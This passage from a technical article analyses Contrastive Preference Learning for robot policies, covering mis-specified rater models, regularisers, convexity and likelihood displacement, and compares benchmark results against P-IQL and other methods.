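Clips with different mistakes can mislead the policy more seriously. Suppose one clip has a mistake worth 1 point at the first step and another has a mistake worth 1.5 points at the last. The rater discounts the late mistake to 0.8 and tends to prefer that clip. With γ = 1, CPL treats this preference as evidence that the late mistake was smaller. Such errors should largely average out if every situation appears equally often early and late in the clips. But if some situations mostly come late, such as letting go of an object, the policy will underestimate how bad mistakes are in them.

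Inverse reinforcement learning is more exposed to this problem. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that none of the standard models of behaviour tolerates a wrong discount factor. A method that infers rewards needs γ to separate the immediate reward from what comes later. CPL does not, so it uses γ only to weight the steps of a segment. γ could also be inferred from the answers, through the drop from 73 to 63 per cent. Hejna and colleagues suggest that future methods could learn γ.

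### Raters who don't value randomness

The theorem also assumes that people judge by soft advantages, which treat unpredictability as worth having. Knox and colleagues defined regret with ordinary, or hard, advantages, and their delivery study tested that version. The two versions differ in the two-state task, again with α = 1:

| State | Action | Hard advantage | Exponential | Soft advantage | Exponential |
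|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R | 0 | 1.00 | −0.28 | 0.755 |
| 1 | L | −1 | 0.37 | −1.41 | 0.245 |
| 2 | u | 0 | 1.00 | −0.13 | 0.881 |
| 2 | d | −2 | 0.14 | −2.13 | 0.119 |

The exponentials of the soft advantages add up to 1 in each state, as a policy's probabilities must. The exponentials of the hard advantages add up to 1.37 in state 1 and 1.14 in state 2. The best action has a hard advantage of 0 and so contributes 1 by itself, which puts the total above 1 in any state with more than one action. No policy can therefore have the hard advantages as its scores.

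If people judge by hard regret and compare only actions in the same state, this does little harm. They choose R over L 73 per cent of the time and u over d 88 per cent of the time, and a policy can match both figures exactly. In general, a policy learned from such comparisons gives each action a probability proportional to exp(hard advantage/α), so a better action always gets a higher probability.

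No policy fits both the comparisons within states and those across them. R and u are the best actions in their states, so both have zero hard regret, and people choose each of them half the time. Under soft advantages, they would choose R only 46 per cent of the time. A policy can predict an even split only if it takes R in state 1 as often as it takes u in state 2, but the comparisons within each state imply 73 and 88 per cent. If people compare all six pairs of actions equally often, the best-fitting policy takes R 72 per cent of the time and u 89 per cent. The ranking of actions is still correct here, and the errors are small.

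Over longer clips, the errors at each step add up. With n possible actions, the mismatch in a state lies between 0 and α log n, so a small α keeps it small. In the two-state task with α = 0.1, the exponentials of the hard advantages in state 1 sum to 1.00005, close to the correct value of 1.

Comparisons of complete runs can be more misleading, even when the policy fits them perfectly. Suppose an agent can enter a corridor that leads to 1.5 points or a room with four doors, each worth 1 point. All runs start in the same place and have deterministic results, so differences in both hard and soft regret reduce to the difference in points. People prefer the corridor run to any one of the door runs 62 per cent of the time. With α = 1, the policy that fits these answers enters the corridor only 29 per cent of the time. The corridor run is the most probable single run, but the four door runs, which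 all begin by entering the room, are more probable together. An agent that always takes its most probable action would therefore enter the room and earn 1 point instead of 1.5.

The theorem guarantees this policy because the maximum entropy goal rewards the agent for having four doors to choose from, but people who care only about points would want the corridor. With α = 0.1, the policy enters the corridor 97 per cent of the time. A small α therefore protects against both problems, though it also makes the scores less sensitive to differences between likely actions.

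Hejna and colleagues' data don't match the soft advantages exactly either. They generated most of their robot comparisons by computer, scoring each clip by its rewards plus the change in value between its start and end. They estimated a state's value by averaging Q over 64 actions sampled from an expert policy, which leaves out the entropy bonus for the choice in that state. Other estimates of the advantage that are equivalent in theory, including the expert's own α log π, disagreed in practice, and they chose the method that usually agreed best with the others.

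### Raters who judge the agent they are watching

Cho and colleagues object to a different part of the assumption. The optimal advantage of an action assumes that the agent acts optimally afterwards, even if a poor policy produced the clip. They define regret as V*(s) − Q^π(s, a), where Q^π is the action's value if the agent keeps following π, the policy that produced the clip. They prove that this regret equals CPL's version plus α times the expected discounted sum of the KL divergences between π and the optimal policy in the states that follow.

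In the two-state task, suppose the clips came from an agent that picks u and d equally often. The divergence in state 2 is 0.43, so the score of R falls from −0.28 to −0.71, while L stays at −1.41 because nothing follows it. People who judge this way choose R over L 67 per cent of the time instead of 75.5 per cent. If the agent always picked d, these people would choose L 73 per cent of the time, and CPL would learn to take L, although R is better for an agent that picks u.

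Only actions missing from the clip are affected. If the clip also shows the agent taking d, CPL can lower the probability of d directly. Cho and colleagues' experiments used computer-generated answers, so they don't show whether people judge by this standard or by the optimal advantage.

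## What goes wrong with limited data, and how is the loss corrected?

The proof that CPL recovers the optimal policy assumes a comparison for every pair of segments. In one set of robot experiments, Hejna and colleagues had 10,000 comparisons between 20,000 segments of 64 steps, which contain up to 1.28 million recorded actions. With so few comparisons, many policies have the same loss, and some of them mostly take actions that are not in the data. Hejna and colleagues therefore changed the loss to favour policies close to the recorded behaviour.

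### Many policies with the same loss

The problem is easiest to see if we write CPL as logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no answer from a weighted sum. Suppose log π is a long list with one entry for every pair of a state and an action. Each comparison then becomes a list x of the same length. Its entry is γᵗ for a pair that occurs at step t of the preferred segment, −γᵗ for one that occurs at step t of the rejected segment, and 0 for all others. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the difference between the segments' scores, apart from the factor α:

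CPL loss = − sum over comparisons of log logistic(α x · log π)

The loss depends on the policy only through these sums, so any change to log π that leaves x · log π the same for every comparison also leaves the loss the same. The set of all such changes is called the null space. Each comparison rules out at most one independent direction of change, so 10,000 comparisons leave most of the 1.28 million dimensions of log π unconstrained.

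Comparing the same segments more often helps less than one might expect, because each comparison gives information only about the difference between two segment totals. Hejna and colleagues' smaller data set has about 3.1 million comparisons, one for every pair of its 2,500 segments, but only 2,499 of those differences are independent.

These counts treat the policy as a table with a separate entry for each action. A neural network tends to act similarly in similar states, which removes much of the freedom to choose among equally good policies, but the network's design determines which of them it learns.

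Hejna and colleagues give an example with one state and three actions. People compare only a₁ and a₂, and they prefer each of them half the time. The loss is lowest when the policy takes a₁ and a₂ equally often, and it doesn't matter how often that is:

- With probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0), the predicted chance that a person prefers a₁ is 50 per cent, and the loss is 0.69 per comparison.
- With probabilities (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), the predicted chance is still 50 per cent, and the loss is still 0.69.

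80 per cent of the time, the second policy takes a₃, an action that nobody has judged. Moving from the first policy to the second lowers log π by 1.61 for both a₁ and a₂, and the probability they lose goes to a₃. As we saw earlier, a policy's scores can't all shift by a constant, because its probabilities must add up to 1. But the scores of a state's recorded actions can still shift together if the probability of an unrecorded action changes to compensate. A robot arm with continuous joints always has unrecorded actions.

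Data without disagreement cause a second problem. If people always prefer a₁ to a₂, the loss at α = 1 is log(1 + π(a₂)/π(a₁)), which keeps falling as a₂ becomes less likely relative to a₁. The loss is 0.105 when a₁ is nine times as likely as a₂, 0.010 when it is 99 times as likely, and zero only when a₂ has a probability of 0. The policy's implied advantage for a₂ is then minus infinity, although a few comparisons aren't enough evidence that an action is infinitely bad. Hejna and colleagues give (1, 0, 0) as the solution, but (0.2, 0, 0.8) also has a loss of zero. A smaller α requires more extreme probabilities for the same loss. With α = 0.1, a₁ must be about 10²⁰ times as likely as a₂ to reach a loss of 0.010.

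This situation is common. If each pair of clips gets only one answer, no pair can have conflicting answers, so a flexible policy can usually fit every answer.

### Is the training problem convex?

Hejna and colleagues also claim that minimising the CPL loss is a convex problem, which would mean that training can't get stuck at a policy that is better than similar policies but not the best overall. For this to hold, the loss must be a convex function, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never falls below the graph. The set of allowed policies must also be convex, meaning that an even mixture of any two allowed policies is also allowed.

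The loss is convex in log π because −log logistic(z) is convex in z and each z is a weighted sum of entries in log π. It isn't strictly convex, since it is flat along the null space, so it can have many minimisers.

The set of allowed policies is not convex when policies are written as log-probabilities. For example, in a state with two actions, averaging the log-probabilities of the policies (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) and then exponentiating gives 0.3 for each action, for a total of 0.6. A policy's probabilities must add up to exactly 1. The published argument relies on the exponential being convex, which proves only that lists of log-probabilities whose exponentials add up to at most 1 form a convex set.

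The claim still holds in the case relevant here, where the state also has an action that never appears in the data. The missing 0.4 can go to that action without changing the loss. Searching over probabilities that total at most 1 then gives the same lowest loss as searching over policies, so the problem is convex in the log-probabilities of the recorded actions. If the data cover every action in some states, the claim can fail. In practice, training adjusts a neural network's weights, and the loss isn't convex in those weights in either case.

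### Making the rejected segment count for less

Since CPL looks only at the difference between two scores, lowering both by the same amount δ costs nothing. Hejna and colleagues multiply the rejected segment's score by a factor λ between 0 and 1, which they call a bias regulariser:

loss = − average of log logistic(S(σ⁺) − λ S(σ⁻))

If both scores now fall by δ, the difference falls by δ − λδ = (1 − λ)δ, and the loss rises. Among policies that tie under the original loss, the new loss is lower for those that give the recorded actions more probability.

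With λ = 0.5, the value in most of the robot experiments, and α = 1, the two policies in the three-action example no longer tie:

1. For (0.5, 0.5, 0), each recorded action scores log 0.5 = −0.69. The difference is −0.69 + 0.35 = −0.35, and the loss is 0.88.
2. For (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), each scores log 0.1 = −2.30. The difference is −2.30 + 1.15 = −1.15, and the loss is 1.43.

The published proof holds the policy fixed and compares two sets of clips. It shows that if both sets have the same CPL loss, the regularised loss is lower for the set to which the policy gives more probability. The same algebra applies to two policies and one set of clips, as here, but it determines which policy has the lower regularised loss only if one of them gives more probability to every comparison.

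The correction also biases the learned policy. In the two-state task from earlier sections, people prefer R to L 75.5 per cent of the time, and the original loss teaches the policy to take R exactly that often. With λ = 0.5, the policy that minimizes the corrected loss takes R 77.8 per cent of the time, however many comparisons there are. The theorem about recovering the optimal policy therefore doesn't cover the loss that Hejna and colleagues used in their main experiments.

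The bias also does not stop the probability of rejected actions from approaching zero. If people always prefer a₁, the regularised loss still falls towards zero as the probability of a₂ does.

### Where the bias came from

Hejna and colleagues adapted the factor λ from *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (An, Zuo and colleagues, 2023). That paper's method also trains a policy on comparisons without a reward network, but instead of regret it starts from the simpler idea that a good policy should act more like the preferred segment than the rejected one.

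An and colleagues measure the distance d between a policy and a segment by taking the distance between the policy's action and the recorded action at each step and averaging over the segment. They then train the policy to maximise

log [exp(−d⁺) / (exp(−d⁺) + exp(−λd⁻))]

where d⁺ is the distance to the preferred segment and d⁻ the distance to the rejected one. With λ = 1, a policy could move away from both segments equally without any penalty, even though people liked one of them. A smaller λ removes this freedom. With λ = 0, the rejected segment drops out and the policy simply imitates the preferred one, so λ sets how much the policy learns from bad examples.

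The second part of the method trains a classifier to label more pairs, because An and colleagues had only 100 to 500 human comparisons per task but many unlabelled recordings. The classifier reads two whole segments and predicts which one a person would prefer. At first, its predictions could change sharply between two nearly identical segments, so the researchers added a penalty that pushes the prediction towards 50 per cent when two segments come from the same recording and largely overlap. The classifier isn't a reward model because it doesn't score single steps.

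The researchers tested the method on D4RL, a standard collection of recorded behaviour for simulated robots. Random behaviour scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The best competing two-phase method learned a reward with a transformer network and then applied Implicit Q-Learning. The last column shows the better result from two algorithms trained on the true rewards.

| Tasks | An and colleagues | Best two-phase rival | True rewards |
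|---|---|---|---|
| Six data sets of walking, running and hopping | 78.8 | 67.8 | 85.1 |
| Two data sets of a robot hand handling a pen | 75.7 | 48.0 | 52.6 |
| Two data sets of kitchen chores | 51.0 | 44.1 | 54.7 |

The hand has 24 joints, and An and colleagues suspect that having so many makes it difficult to learn values. The human answers came partly from an existing data set and partly from the researchers, who followed written rules such as preferring the robot that gets further. In one task, removing λ or the overlap penalty made the results much worse, though the exact strength of either mattered little.

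An and colleagues also tried the method on a small language model. They dropped λ and penalised the model for departing from its original version. People preferred the trained model's answers to the original's in 69.7 per cent of comparisons, compared with 66.7 per cent for a model trained with PPO. With 300 prompts for each, this gap is too small to show which method is better.

When Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on human comparisons, they kept this classifier and its settings. They replaced the loss with CPL's and used a probabilistic policy instead of An and colleagues' deterministic one.

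### Other ways to stay close to the data

Hejna and colleagues tried two more regularisers. The first adds a behaviour cloning term to the CPL loss:

loss = CPL loss − β × average of log π(a|s) over the recorded actions

They derive it by requiring the policy to stay within a fixed KL divergence of the behaviour policy, which produced the data. The weight β, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the policy is pulled toward the behaviour policy.

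The second variant scores an action by log [π(a|s)/μ(a|s)] instead of log π(a|s), where μ is a reference policy trained by behaviour cloning. It assumes that raters judge actions relative to the reference, which might hold if they only see a fixed range of behaviour. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) present CPL in this form from the start in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*.

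The table applies each version to the three-action example with α = 1. The reference policy is (0.5, 0.5, 0), the policy behaviour cloning would learn from the data.

| Loss | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| CPL alone | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Bias, λ = 0.5 | 0.88 | 1.43 |
| Behaviour cloning, β = 1 | 1.39 | 3.00 |
| Reference policy alone | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Reference policy and bias, λ = 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.91 |

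The reference policy μ alone leaves the tie in place. In the difference between two scores, log μ contributes a number that doesn't depend on π, so the null space is unchanged. The reference policy changes only the odds between recorded actions. If people like a₁ and a₂ equally but the reference takes a₁ four times as often, the new policy will too. The theory behind the formula rules out actions that the reference never takes, but no term in the loss enforces this. Hejna and colleagues combined the reference with a bias of λ = 0.75.

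Behaviour cloning is the only one of these corrections that keeps the probabilities of all recorded actions away from zero. If people always prefer a₁ to a₂, the best policy with β = 1 is (0.75, 0.25, 0). The weakness of behaviour cloning is that it also pulls the policy towards actions that people always reject. The bias performed best in Hejna and colleagues' experiments.

Pretraining with behaviour cloning changes the policy's starting point instead of the loss. In the three-action example, the comparisons don't push the probability of a₃ up or down. A policy that starts at one-third for each action therefore stays there and takes the unjudged action a third of the time, while one that starts close to (0.5, 0.5, 0) stays there and rarely takes it. Like the cloning term, pretraining teaches good and bad behaviour alike, which may be why it helped on some robot tasks and hurt on others.

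### Pulling and pushing the mean action

Under the fixed-width Gaussian policies described earlier, a recorded action's score is −α times its squared distance from the policy's mean. Each comparison therefore moves the mean towards the preferred actions and away from the rejected ones.

Suppose one joint should move by 0.6 according to the preferred segment and by 0.1 according to the rejected one, in the same state. The preferred action's lead is

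−(mean − 0.6)² + (mean − 0.1)² = mean − 0.35

The squares cancel, so the lead grows without limit as the mean increases, and no finite mean minimises the loss. If the same two actions recur over all 64 steps and α is 0.1, the policy predicts the person's choice with 99 per cent probability at a mean of 1.07 and with 99.99 per cent at 1.79. Training therefore moves the mean past the preferred action, and the movement slows as the prediction improves but doesn't stop. If several joints move at once, the mean can also move perpendicular to the line between the two actions without changing the loss.

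With the bias, the squares no longer cancel and there is a best mean:

best mean = preferred + λ/(1 − λ) × (preferred − rejected)

For λ = 0.5 the best action is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, so the policy still overshoots the preferred action by 0.5, the full distance between the two actions. With λ = 0.75 the best action is 2.1. An and colleagues' loss uses plain distances instead of squared ones, and its best action for this pair is 0.6 for any λ below 1, because the push from the rejected action doesn't grow with distance.

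Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion*, arrive at the same formula in a more general analysis of training on fixed data. They give the pull towards good actions a total weight p and the push from bad ones a total weight q, and find three outcomes for a fixed-width Gaussian:

- If p is greater than q, the mean settles at a finite point beyond the average good action. The distance grows without limit as q approaches p.
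- If p equals q, the mean drifts for ever, unless the good and bad actions have the same average.
- If p is less than q, no stable resting point exists.

This happens because the push away from a rejected action grows as the policy's mean moves further from it. If the mean starts 0.4 away and each training step widens the gap by 10%, the gap is 47 after 50 steps. With a finite set of actions, the push has a fixed upper limit, although the probability of the rejected action still approaches zero.

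These results assume that each example keeps the same weight throughout training. In CPL, a comparison counts for less once the policy predicts it well, so the effect is milder. But CPL trains for 300,000 steps after pretraining, with 96 comparisons in each, so it uses every comparison in a set of 10,000 about 2,900 times.

The bias also protects some states less than others. Huo and colleagues show that shrinking every push by a constant factor restores stability only if the shrunken total is below p. For CPL, this means λ = 0.5 is enough in states where rejected actions have less than twice the weight of preferred ones. Two clips usually pass through different states, so some states may appear only in rejected clips. No preferred action pulls the mean back in those states, and only the network's tendency to output similar actions in nearby states limits the drift.

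Huo and colleagues propose leaving the push unchanged near the rejected action and fading it out exponentially beyond a set distance. They also prove that a strong enough pull towards a reference policy restores stability. In CPL, the behaviour cloning term provides such a pull, but dividing by μ does not, for the same reason that it did not break the tie.

Another problem can arise if the network also learns the Gaussian's width σ, as in Hejna and colleagues' experiments with human comparisons. The forces on the mean are proportional to 1/σ², so they become 100 times as strong when σ shrinks to a tenth of its size. For this reason, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rejected a log-probability loss in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*. Their loss uses only the mean, which they confine to a fixed range. It adds the mean's squared distance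 from the preferred action to the inverse of its squared distance from the rejected one. The push away from the rejected action is therefore strongest nearby and fades with distance, whereas in CPL it grows with distance.

The squared error also appears with policies that have no simple formula for log π. *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies* (2026) uses a network's prediction error in place of log π.

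### When the preferred behaviour becomes less likely

A related failure can occur when language models are trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), a loss that raises the probability of a preferred response relative to a rejected one. In this failure, called likelihood displacement, the preferred response becomes less probable even though its probability relative to the rejected one increases. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes a tendency for both probabilities to fall towards zero.

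The three-action example shows how this can happen in CPL. Suppose people always prefer a₁ to a₂, and training moves the policy from (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.01, 0.89). The loss falls from 0.59 to 0.10, even though the policy now takes the preferred action a fifth as often. The bias regulariser with λ = 0.5 doesn't prevent this, because the regularised loss also falls, from 0.82 to 0.69. The policy (0.9, 0.1, 0) has a lower regularised loss of 0.30, but training may not reach it.

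Because the loss depends on the ratio of the two responses' probabilities, it is easier to reduce by lowering the rejected response's probability than by raising the preferred one's. Cutting the rejected response's probability from 0.01 to 0.001 reduces the loss as much as raising the preferred one's from 0.1 to 1. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) cites a 2024 analysis by Feng and colleagues, which found that DPO tends to lower rejected responses first and that its results depend strongly on the supervised training that precedes it. In CPL, pretraining has the same role as this supervised training.

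Displacement is worse when the preferred and rejected responses are similar. In an experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a single training step on one pair raised the probability of the preferred response and lowered that of the rejected one. It also raised the probability of responses similar in meaning to the preferred one, but barely affected an unrelated response. In the same way, lowering the probability of a rejected response could also lower that of a preferred response that resembles it.

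*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) describes a remedy from 2025 that measures how similar the network's internal representations of the two responses in a pair are, and removes pairs whose responses are too similar. In tests on language models, this could reduce displacement more effectively than adding a supervised imitation term, the counterpart of CPL's behaviour cloning regulariser.

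## How well does it work on simulated robot tasks?

Hejna and colleagues first reported tests of CPL on simulated robots in 2023 and published the final version in 2024. Their main tests used the bias regulariser from the previous section, with λ = 0.5. CPL clearly beat P-IQL, the main two-phase alternative, when the policy's input was measurements, but only slightly when it was camera images. Two other groups have since rerun CPL on new data, where it usually did worse than P-IQL.

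### Six tasks for a robot arm

Most of the tests come from MetaWorld, a standard collection of tasks for a simulated robot arm. The six tasks are picking an object out of a bin, pressing a button, opening a door, opening a drawer, sliding a plate and sweeping an object into a hole. Hejna and colleagues changed the standard version by moving the goal between attempts and letting the policy see where it was, because a moving goal that the policy can't see would make the reward look random. They also varied the arm's starting position, and they removed earlier positions from the state to make the task closer to Markov.

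To make the recordings, the researchers trained one policy per task with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a maximum entropy algorithm, and aimed to stop at a success rate of about 50 per cent. They then recorded 2,500 attempts, adding random noise to the actions. The success rate in the recordings ranged from 16 per cent on the button task to 60 per cent on the drawer task. The researchers drew random 64-step segments from these recordings.

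The experiments used two kinds of data set. The sparse one has 20,000 segments, each used in a single comparison, giving 10,000 comparisons. The dense one has 2,500 segments but compares every possible pair, about 3.1 million. The dense set therefore covers fewer situations but gives far more information about how its segments rank. The policy received either a list of measurements or 64-by-64-pixel camera images.

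### Labels from an expert program

The researchers calculated the labels for the MetaWorld clips instead of collecting them from people. For each task, they trained another SAC policy, which they call the oracle, until it always succeeded, then used its estimates of state values to calculate each clip's regret. They put all the recordings into the oracle's training data before it started learning, so that its estimates would be accurate in the situations the clips show.

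The answers follow the regret model by construction, so good results on them show that the CPL loss can turn regret-based answers into a policy, but are no evidence that people judge by regret.

The labels also suit P-IQL, because a reward learned from regret-based answers estimates the optimal advantage, and Hejna and colleagues expected this to help. The MetaWorld tests thus compare supervised learning and offline reinforcement learning as ways to train a policy from the same answers.

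The labels contain errors too, because the ways of calculating regret from an oracle disagree in practice. On the four tasks where the researchers compared them, the method they chose agreed with each of the others only 59 to 74 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. One of the other methods uses the oracle's own log-probabilities, the quantity that CPL fits, and it agreed with the chosen labels 61 to 74 per cent of the time. So although the labels came from the regret model, CPL was trained on many that its own scoring rule would have reversed.

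### Success rates

The researchers compared CPL with these methods:

- P-IQL is the two-phase method described earlier.
- Supervised fine-tuning imitates all the segments at first and then only the preferred ones.
- PPO optimises a learned reward, with a penalty for moving away from its starting policy. Its extra simulator steps gave it 4 times as much data as CPL had in the sparse set and 25 times as much as in the dense one.
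- Behaviour cloning on the best recordings imitates the top 5 or 10 per cent of attempts, chosen by the true reward.

Each policy made 25 test attempts after every 5,000 training steps, or every 2,500 with images. The reported score is the highest point on the curve of success rates, averaged over eight neighbouring checkpoints and then over four training runs, or three with images.

Hejna and colleagues report the peak score because supervised learning can overfit if training goes on too long, while algorithms such as P-IQL take longer to reach their best. Papers on offline reinforcement learning often report the score after a fixed number of steps, which would penalise CPL for overfitting. Reaching the peak score requires knowing when to stop training, and finding that out on a real robot would take many test runs.

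The table gives success rates in per cent for two of the four data sets. "Fine-tuning" means supervised fine-tuning.

| Data | Method | Bin | Button | Door | Drawer | Plate | Sweep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements, dense | CPL | 80.0 | 24.5 | 80.0 | 83.6 | 61.1 | 70.4 |
| | P-IQL | 70.6 | 16.2 | 69.0 | 71.1 | 49.6 | 60.6 |
| | Fine-tuning | 66.9 | 21.6 | 63.3 | 62.6 | 41.6 | 51.9 |
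| | PPO | 83.7 | 22.7 | 79.3 | 66.7 | 51.5 | 55.3 |
| Images, sparse | CPL | 78.5 | 31.3 | 70.2 | 79.5 | 61.0 | 72.0 |
| | P-IQL | 80.0 | 27.2 | 74.8 | 80.3 | 54.8 | 72.5 |
| | Fine-tuning | 71.5 | 22.3 | 65.2 | 67.5 | 41.3 | 55.8 |

Averages over the six tasks show how the gap changes across all four data sets. The researchers did not run PPO with images.

| Data | CPL | P-IQL | Fine-tuning | PPO |
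|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements, dense | 66.6 | 56.2 | 51.3 | 59.9 |
| Measurements, sparse | 67.9 | 63.1 | 51.4 | 59.6 |
| Images, dense | 64.5 | 61.5 | 53.3 | – |
| Images, sparse | 65.4 | 64.9 | 53.9 | – |

CPL beat supervised fine-tuning on every task in every data set. Fine-tuning first imitates all the segments and then stops using the rejected ones, so CPL probably gained from learning what to avoid. CPL also did much better than the recordings, which had an average success rate of 44 per cent, and than behaviour cloning on the best tenth of them, which reached 48 per cent.

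The results against P-IQL are closer. With measurements, CPL scored higher on all six tasks using dense comparisons and on five using sparse comparisons, where P-IQL led on the door task by 79.0 to 77.9. With images, CPL scored higher on five tasks using dense comparisons, one of them by less than a point, but on only two using sparse comparisons. Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between training runs. For example, the reported spread for CPL on the door task with sparse comparisons is ±9.3 points.

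Hejna and colleagues conclude that CPL's lead grows when comparisons are denser. The averages support this, but the lead grew because P-IQL's score fell by seven points while CPL's fell by about one. It is still impressive that CPL's score fell so little with an eighth as many segments.

Switching from measurements to images raised P-IQL's average and slightly lowered CPL's, although Hejna and colleagues presented CPL as a method for inputs on which reinforcement learning struggles. They suspect that P-IQL benefited from random shifts of the images during training, a common technique that improves value estimates and has no equivalent for measurements. So CPL roughly matched reinforcement learning on images of this size, and the tests did not show that it gains an advantage as inputs become more complex.

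PPO beat CPL on the bin task with dense comparisons, and on the door and plate tasks with sparse ones. PPO had far more data, but Hejna and colleagues found it hard to tune. Its results depended heavily on the size of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and the researchers had to keep the randomness of its actions above a minimum.

### Running cost and sensitivity to settings

CPL's clearest benefit with images is that it trains faster and with fewer parameters, as described earlier. It took 10.2 hours to train, compared with 16.5 for P-IQL, and used less than a quarter of the parameters. The running times may slightly overstate CPL's advantage, because the researchers gave every method the same batches of whole segments, 6,144 images at a time in this test. P-IQL can learn from single steps and might manage with smaller batches.

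On the drawer task with measurements, the researchers varied CPL's two main settings, trying α at 0.02, 0.1 and 0.5 and λ at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. CPL generally performed well with all of these values. They could have raised the scores by tuning the settings further, especially λ, so the main results are probably not the best that CPL can do on this task.

To test the effect of density alone, the researchers kept the number of segments at 5,000 and raised the number of comparisons per segment from 2 to 16. CPL improved on every task except the plate task. P-IQL changed less and sometimes got worse. Its reward network apparently could no longer fit all the answers. In the training logs for the door task, the network's loss was near zero with 2 comparisons per segment and about 0.16 with 16.

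The researchers tuned every method on 10,000 comparisons and kept those settings for the larger sets. They reasonably count P-IQL's need for extra tuning as a drawback, but a better-tuned reward network might have improved P-IQL's results on the dense data, where CPL's lead was largest.

### Answers from people

Hejna and colleagues also tested CPL on human comparisons of simulated walking and hopping robots. The recordings came from D4RL, described in the previous section, where an expert scores 100. The comparisons came from a data set that Changyeon Kim and colleagues had published with their Preference Transformer. That method first learns the reward with a transformer and then applies Implicit Q-Learning.

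Each "medium-expert" set, which mixes recordings of a mediocre policy and an expert one, had 100 comparisons. Each "medium-replay" set, which records what an agent did while training up to a mediocre level, had 500.

| Data set | Comparisons | CPL | P-IQL | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium-expert | 100 | 109.2 | 99.9 | 110.2 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 500 | 48.3 | 71.6 | 76.6 |
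| Hopper, medium-expert | 100 | 109.1 | 88.6 | 86.7 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 500 | 72.4 | 60.2 | 78.9 |

Compared with P-IQL and the Preference Transformer, CPL was far ahead on one set, level with the best method on another, between the two on a third, and far behind on the fourth. Its average score was 84.8, versus 80.1 for P-IQL and 88.1 for the Preference Transformer.

CPL learned from these few answers indirectly. The researchers trained it on many more pairs, which they had labelled with An and colleagues' classifier from the previous section. That classifier is a second network that can make mistakes, so the results measure CPL and the classifier together. They show that the combination can work with 100 human answers when many unlabelled recordings are available.

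Hejna and colleagues suggest that CPL did poorly on Walker medium-replay because the answers may not follow the regret model. Kim's team had told them that a single person gave the answers, using rules planned in advance. This is plausible, because a simple rule for choosing between walking robots could ignore what the best policy would have done. But Hejna's team did not test the explanation, for example by collecting new answers without the rules. If the same person used similar rules for the hopper, it would be unclear why CPL did well there.

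The mixture of behaviour in medium-replay is another possible cause. The recordings come from many stages of training, and in later experiments CPL did poorly on recordings from several policies. But Hopper medium-replay is the same kind of mixture, and CPL did better on it.

### When other groups reran CPL

Hejna and colleagues published their code and MetaWorld recordings, and warned that the correct version of MetaWorld is necessary. Two groups have since used CPL as a baseline for new methods, using MetaWorld recordings they made themselves.

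Cho and colleagues used the same six tasks as the original paper. The recordings in one pair of data sets came from a single policy, and those in the other came from a mixture of policies with success rates of 20 and 50 per cent. Each pair has a dense and a sparse version. They labelled the clips with regret calculated from an SAC oracle but did not retrain the oracle on the recordings, so they warn that their labels may be noisier. They also used the raw recordings without cutting any attempt short.

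In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) used ten MetaWorld tasks and only 50 or 500 comparisons. For each task they saved versions of an SAC policy at four stages of training, from poor to good, and took equal numbers of recordings from each. They labelled each pair using the best policy's log-probabilities for the recorded actions. CPL is based on the same score, so these labels should suit it well.

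The table shows average success rates. "Imitation" is supervised fine-tuning in the first study and behaviour cloning in the second. The last column gives the method each group proposed, which for the second study is the version with a transformer network.

| Data | CPL | P-IQL | Imitation | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues: one policy, dense | 50.9 | 62.7 | 58.4 | 68.2 |
| One policy, sparse | 51.1 | 68.7 | 55.4 | 71.7 |
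| Mixed policies, dense | 34.1 | 52.3 | 42.7 | 57.5 |
| Mixed policies, sparse | 40.4 | 57.8 | 44.0 | 66.2 |
| Taranovic and colleagues: 50 comparisons | 42.9 | 48.9 | 46.2 | 51.6 |
| 500 comparisons | 67.6 | 70.7 | 57.3 | 78.2 |

Researchers usually find that their own method wins, as they did in the original CPL paper and in these two. The comparison between CPL and P-IQL in these two papers is more informative because neither group had a stake in it. P-IQL was ahead in all six rows.

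Success rates can't be compared between studies because the recordings and set-ups differ too much. CPL pressed the button in about 25 to 31 per cent of attempts in the original paper, 50 to 64 per cent in Cho and colleagues' tests and 70 to 87 per cent in the latest tests.

The first study's results are the most damaging for CPL. It beat P-IQL in one of 24 combinations of task and data set, and supervised fine-tuning in three. On the bin task with dense comparisons, it succeeded in 22.7 per cent of attempts when trained on recordings from one policy and 1.2 per cent when trained on mixed recordings, compared with 80 per cent in the original test.

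Cho and colleagues attribute CPL's weaker results to its assumption that the agent acts optimally after each recorded action, which is less accurate when the clips come from policies of different quality. CPL's performance did drop more than P-IQL's when they switched from one policy to a mixture. But it was already behind on recordings from a single policy, where that explanation is weaker. The noisier labels or the uncut recordings could be responsible, and the study did not test them separately. Denser comparisons didn't help CPL in these tests.

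CPL did better in the second study, but its results depended heavily on the number of comparisons. With 500, it beat behaviour cloning by ten points on average and had the best score of any method on the button and drawer tasks, though it was about three points behind P-IQL overall. With 50, it did worse on average than behaviour cloning, which imitates the same recordings without using the comparisons.

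CPL was weaker on four walking, running and hopping tasks. With 50 comparisons, it scored lower than behaviour cloning on all four. With 500, it scored lower on three but higher on the two-legged walker, where CPL scored 446 points, behaviour cloning 266 and P-IQL 947.

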